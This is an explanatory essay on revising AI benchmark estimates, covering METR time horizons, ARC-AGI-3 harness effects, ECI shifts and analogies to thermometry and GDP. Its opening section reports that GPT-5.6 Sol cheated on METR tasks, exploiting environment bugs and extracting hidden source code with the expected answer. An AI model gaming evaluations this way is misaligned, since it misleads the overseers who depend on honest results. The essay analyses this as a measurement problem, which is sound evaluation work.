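Sometimes evaluators have to decide what a success is. In METR's tests, cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

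| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model solves three of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four tasks. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have solved any number of those four, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Discarding the four tasks assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the other six, which is doubtful if it cheats when it is stuck. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR without results for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

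The three horizons measure different things, so none of them corrects another. The first measures which tasks Sol completes within the rules when it is free to break them, so it depends on Sol's propensity to cheat as well as its capability. The last measures which tasks Sol can get the grader to accept by any means, including cheating. To measure the horizon Sol would have if it couldn't cheat, METR would need new runs with the loopholes closed. Different instructions might also help, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. By contrast, METR's software correction in March 2026 changed its estimates without changing what they measured.

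METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Evaluators can count cheating as failure only if they detect it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before changing its result. Any cheating they miss still lengthens the model's measured time horizon.

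### One model under two harnesses

Evaluators can check a harness by trying to reproduce a published result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 on the benchmark before testing other models. A match suggests that the new setup works like the developer's, but both could have the same fault.

Harnesses can also differ by design. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and its scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses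 long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs confirm that the harness can make a large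 difference.

The Standard harness worked as ARC Prize intended, so Astra's 62.7% did not need correcting, as it would have if a bug had made the harness lose notes that the model meant to keep. The two scores measure different systems. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, in which ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is more relevant to customers who will use those features. ARC Prize now reports both results, with labels.

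Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain was 92 points, but it is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 points come from changing the harness.

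## Whether revising an estimate is a sign of a defect

METR has published three values for the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3: 94 minutes with its first task suite, around 110 minutes in the abstract of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, and 121 minutes with its enlarged suite. Revising the published estimate for the same model in this way need not mean that the measure doesn't work, though a critic may take it as a sign of that because o3 can't have three horizons at once. Scientists have revised thermometers many times, and few people conclude that nobody can measure temperature.

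### What can change an estimate

Government statisticians routinely revise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, for four reasons. They publish a first estimate before most of the tax and company records are in, then update it as more data arrive. When they choose a new base year for prices, every inflation-adjusted figure changes because the scale has changed. Sometimes they correct a mistake, such as a company reporting thousands as millions. They also sometimes change what GDP includes, which changes the figure even though the country produced the same amount. In 2013, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count spending on research and development as investment, which raised GDP for past years as well.

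AI estimates change for the same reasons. More data can change an estimate that was sound when the evaluator made it. For example, a model's estimated ability may rise after it has answered 100 items instead of five. Refitting a scale can also change the estimates for models that nobody retested. Epoch AI warns that this happens on the ECI, and item response theory has the same problem when the group of tested models changes. Evaluators also correct mistakes, such as wrong answer keys or the penalty in METR's software that made its curves too shallow. Finally, they may change the target by using different tasks, another harness or a new definition of success.

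One can tell these causes apart by asking whether the old estimate was a good estimate of its original target, given the data at the time. It was good if the evaluator has only gathered more data since, but not if the evaluator made a mistake. If the target has changed, the old and new estimates may both be right, because they are estimates of different things.

A single revision can have several causes. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and left 102 unchanged, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The new tasks provided more data. The alterations and removals mostly corrected faults, such as confusing instructions, grading errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes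 the quantity it is estimating. At the same time, it replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, a widely used program from UK AISI.

### How thermometers and their theory improved together

Early thermometer makers faced a problem much like that of AI evaluators. To learn how the height of a mercury column depends on temperature, they had to measure both, but they had no trusted way to measure temperature without a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, calls this the problem of nomic measurement. He argues that scientists solved it gradually, without finding a starting point beyond doubt.

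Early developers of the thermometer started from sensation. They had some reason to trust a tube whose liquid rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold. They could then use the tube to correct the sensations that had first supported it. For example, a bowl of water may feel warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but the tube gives a single reading. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on an earlier standard and then improves on it.

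Even the boiling point of water needed revision, because the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and the amount of air dissolved in the water. In 1777, a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam instead. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was correct, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.

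Voudouris and colleagues think AI evaluation is at a similar stage. They point out that early thermometry made progress despite a wrong theory of heat, because researchers stated their assumptions openly enough for others to refine them.

METR made a comparison like Regnault's when it changed its software. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, Vivaria and Inspect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes with Vivaria and 59 with Inspect, while o3's was 94 with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, so the software had some effect on their results. METR also tested three models on the new suite with both programs, and each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes.

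The philosopher Eran Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, explains why an estimate can change even if the instrument behaves as before. He distinguishes an instrument's indications from the measurement outcome, which people infer from the indications using a model of how the instrument works. For Tal, calibration consists of building and testing such models. METR's indications are passes and failures, and its outcome is a horizon in minutes. METR infers the horizon using its human times and an assumption about the shape of the curve. If it finds a better curve, it should report a different horizon for the same passes and failures.

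Chang and Tal show that revision is compatible with good measurement, but that doesn't make any particular revision a good one. Thermometry is also an example chosen because we know it succeeded, and people have refined plenty of other measures that later turned out to measure nothing useful. Regnault could always repeat a test on water, but AI evaluators can't always repeat a test on an old model, because it can become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the first suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software around them, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

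### When the stated uncertainty is too small

Physicists have revised their values for the constants of nature many times, and they publish an uncertainty with each value. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, checked whether later, better values fell within these uncertainties. The later values fell outside much more often than they should have, so the stated uncertainties were often too small.

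The speed of light is one of their examples. In 1929, the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941, based on more recent measurements, he recommended 299,776, again give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458. The first estimate was within its stated error, but the revised one missed by about 16, four times its stated error.

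Physicists can calculate the error from scatter in their measurements, but it's much harder to estimate an unknown error that shifts every measurement the same way. METR leaves a similar gap in its intervals by treating the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals became 14% wider. Even the wider intervals leave out systematic errors, such as those from testers who are consistently slower than the professionals they are meant to represent. METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of curve, which is why some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons fell outside them.

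### Can revision protect a measure from failure?

A sceptic could accept everything Chang says and still object that revision makes a measure impossible to refute. Suppose models with long time horizons keep doing badly at real work. A defender could reply that the suite needs messier tasks, then that METR timed the wrong kind of professional, then that the curve has the wrong shape. Each reply might be reasonable, but if the defender always has another one, no result will count against the measure.

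The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a change to a theory progressive if it leads to new predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerating if it only explains away results that the theory got wrong. Some changes to the time horizon are progressive in this sense. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, for example, predicted results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fit.

The change of suite has not been tested as thoroughly. Among models released since 2024, the horizon doubled every 109 days on the old suite and every 89 days on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from each suite's horizon for Opus 4.5, the old doubling time predicts about 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and the new one about 9 hours. Both predictions are well inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee reports, so the result can't show that the revision was an improvement.

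### Before and after

The table shows how several published estimates changed, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR gives them. Horizons are 50% time horizons in minutes. GPT-5's horizon on the old suite is 138 minutes in METR's comparison, but METR had earlier reported it as 137 (two hours and 17 minutes).

| Estimate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
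| GPT-5, new suite | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3, new suite | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4, new suite | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new suite | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), new suite | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), new suite | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| METR's doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | −21% |
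| ECI values, between editions | varies by model | varies by model | up to about 1 point |
| UK AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks | 8 months | 4.7 months | −41% |

All seven models kept their order. This supports using horizons to rank models, although most of the gaps between these models are so large that a change of order was unlikely.

The UK AISI estimate describes a trend, not a model. Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months raises yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. A trend can change this much even if every old score stays the same, because new models may do better than the old trend predicted. An evaluator can check whether this happened by fitting the trend again using only the old models. If the doubling time is still 8 months, progress has sped up since. If it is now close to 4.7 months, the original estimate was wrong.

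METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed mainly because its horizon estimates for the same models changed, so the new figure is a revised account of the past. The two figures use overlapping but not identical sets of models.

### Are the new values inside the old intervals?

Six of the seven new horizons are inside the old intervals. This is little reassurance, because the old and new suites share most of their tasks, which made the new horizons unlikely to fall outside those intervals.

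In the mathematics test example, a model passed 60 of 100 items, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. If the evaluator keeps those results and adds 34 items, enlarging the test by the same proportion as METR enlarged its suite, the new score will rise above the old interval only if the model passes all 34 new items, and fall below it only if the model passes seven or fewer. If the evaluator instead used 134 completely new items, the score would fall outside the old interval about 14% of the time, even with the same model and no mistakes.

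METR kept 155 of its 170 original tasks in some form. It points out that the intervals for its doubling times show how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites overlap substantially. The same applies to the horizons of single models. The old intervals were also very wide, with the one for Opus 4.5 running from less than two hours to more than 21.

The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval. If the suites had been independent, we would expect about one value in seven to fall outside its old interval by chance, but because they overlap so much, a value outside the interval is more surprising. However, both of this model's horizons are in the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's curve, so the 57% drop probably exaggerates how much METR's view of the model's ability changed.

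A better check would be to calculate an interval for the change itself. An evaluator could repeatedly resample the tasks, calculate the old and new horizons from each sample, and record the difference. The sampling variation from tasks common to both suites would then largely cancel out. Other researchers could do this because METR has published the results from both suites.

Even that would not show how often METR's intervals contain the true horizon. Henrion and Fischhoff could check coverage because later measurements of the constants were so much more precise that they could stand in for the true values. METR's new estimates are not nearly precise enough for that, since the new interval for GPT-5 still runs from about two to eight hours.

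### Do the revisions run in one direction?

If a statistical office knows that it will raise its first estimate of GDP next month, it should publish the higher figure now. Good revisions are therefore hard to predict. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests an uncorrected bias.

Changing the task suite raised the horizons of all five models released in 2025 and lowered those of both versions of GPT-4. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 16 to 59, so progress since 2023 now looks faster. The seven changes are much weaker evidence of a bias than seven independent changes would be, because all the models were tested on the same tasks. One batch of tasks that happened to suit strong models and not weak ones could have produced the whole pattern.

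METR's next revision, a correction to its software in March, lowered the horizons of recent models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes, in October 2026. The estimate had therefore risen from 289 minutes to 320 and fallen back to about 294. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would miss two revisions that nearly cancelled out.

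It's hard to predict whether METR's next revision will raise or lower these horizons. Most of the alternative methods METR tried in March would lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but counting the people who failed a task would raise them. The effect of an audit that rechecks only a model's failures is easier to predict, and evaluators can see the bias in the audit's plan before they look at any results.

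### Do independent methods agree?

A revision is more convincing if it brings an estimate closer to one from a method with different weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis can reveal problems with METR's curve, but it uses METR's tasks and human times, so if those are wrong, both analyses will be wrong.

The ECI seems to favour METR's old suite over its new one, but that agreement is built into the calculation. At the index's launch, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a figure it got by comparing the index with METR's horizons before the change. In an early version of the index, GPT-4 was at 125.7 and GPT-5 was at 150. That gap of 24.3 points implies that GPT-5's horizon is about 29 times as long as GPT-4's. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, METR's old suite gave a ratio of 26 and its new suite gives 61.

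OpenAI's data on its own research are more useful because they come from different tasks. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If we fit METR's type of curve to the two success rates for each of those months, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about two and a quarter hours, doubling roughly every five months.

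This calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each curve and some extrapolation to shorter tasks. The horizons it gives are far below METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but they grow at a fairly similar pace. This gives some support to METR's claim of rapid growth, but not to using its horizons as a guide to research at OpenAI. The data are too rough, and come from too different a period, to show which of METR's suites gave the better trend.

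Naam finds much slower growth at OpenAI from June to October when the required success rate is 80%. The same two curves also suggest slower growth, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 to 16 minutes, but this requires extrapolating far below the two-hour tasks. Whether an independent method agrees with METR can therefore depend on the success rate chosen.

### Can outsiders check the reason?

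METR does well on this test. It published old and new horizons side by side, explained why it had changed the tasks, and released the data and code for its analysis. Its results page includes a log of updates that gives the date of the March correction. Nguyen and Fithian, as well as ErnestScribbler, could criticise the method in detail because so much of the material is public.

Most of the tasks are private, however, so outsiders can't check whether METR was right to remove or alter a particular one. METR also says it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks. Nothing suggests that it picked tasks to get a certain trend, but it could rule this out for the next suite by writing down the selection rule before testing any models. METR says it learned from the update how important it is to define the range of tasks it wants to measure.

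METR also decides which estimates to publish. Its policy is to release a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. In September 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. METR attributes these gaps to limited capacity, which is plausible because one evaluation typically takes at least a week or two. But unpublished estimates can't appear in the record of revisions, so if METR holds back the most doubtful ones, that record will make the method look more stable than it is.

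Epoch AI explains why ECI values change in general, but not why a particular model's value changed. It also says that it may revisit the values of 130 and 150 that fix the scale. The shifts so far have been small. One point corresponds to about 15% in time horizon by Epoch AI's conversion, and to about four weeks of progress at the rate found in the paper behind the index. A shift of that size matters mainly to a reader comparing two models that are a point apart.

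### Updates, faults and changed questions

The shifts in the ECI are ordinary updates. Epoch AI's users knew in advance that the values would move, and the movements are small compared with the differences between generations of models. A list of reasons for each shift would make it easier to confirm that the shifts are ordinary. UK AISI's new doubling time is also an ordinary update if it reflects better results from newer models, though people who planned around the old figure still have to change their plans.

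METR's correction in March exposed a fault, because the old horizons were wrong estimates of what METR itself meant to measure. More tasks or more attempts would not have reliably revealed this, since the same software would have analysed them. The fault did little damage to the measure as a whole, because a change of up to 20% is small next to intervals that often span a factor of two in each direction. The corrections to FrontierMath exposed a more serious fault, since Epoch AI had at first greatly underestimated the share of faulty problems.

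The change of suite in January contained all three. METR repaired faulty tasks, gathered more data on long ones, and altered the mix of difficulty. The extra data lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Researchers could separate the other effects by recalculating the new horizons in steps, first with only the 102 unchanged tasks, then with the repaired tasks added, and finally with the 73 new ones. If most of the faster growth appeared only in the last step, it would come from the choice of new tasks rather than from corrected mistakes.

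That result would matter to a realist, who can call the new horizons more accurate only if both suites measure the same property. An instrumentalist would ask which suite better predicts how models perform on work that neither includes. METR considers the new suite an improvement overall, and the repaired tasks and narrower intervals support this. The finding of faster growth since 2023 is less well supported, because it depends partly on a mix of tasks that METR didn't choose by a fixed rule.

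The suite that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026 more openly changes what is being measured, because it includes work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at one task, scoring philosophical arguments, and quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as welcoming the move towards more creative evaluations. If METR combined such tasks with programming in a single horizon, a model's estimate could fall even if the model programmed as well as before. That fall would not show that the earlier estimate was wrong. To show how much of the change came from the new tasks, METR would have to test some of the same models on both suites, as it did in January, before their developers withdraw them.
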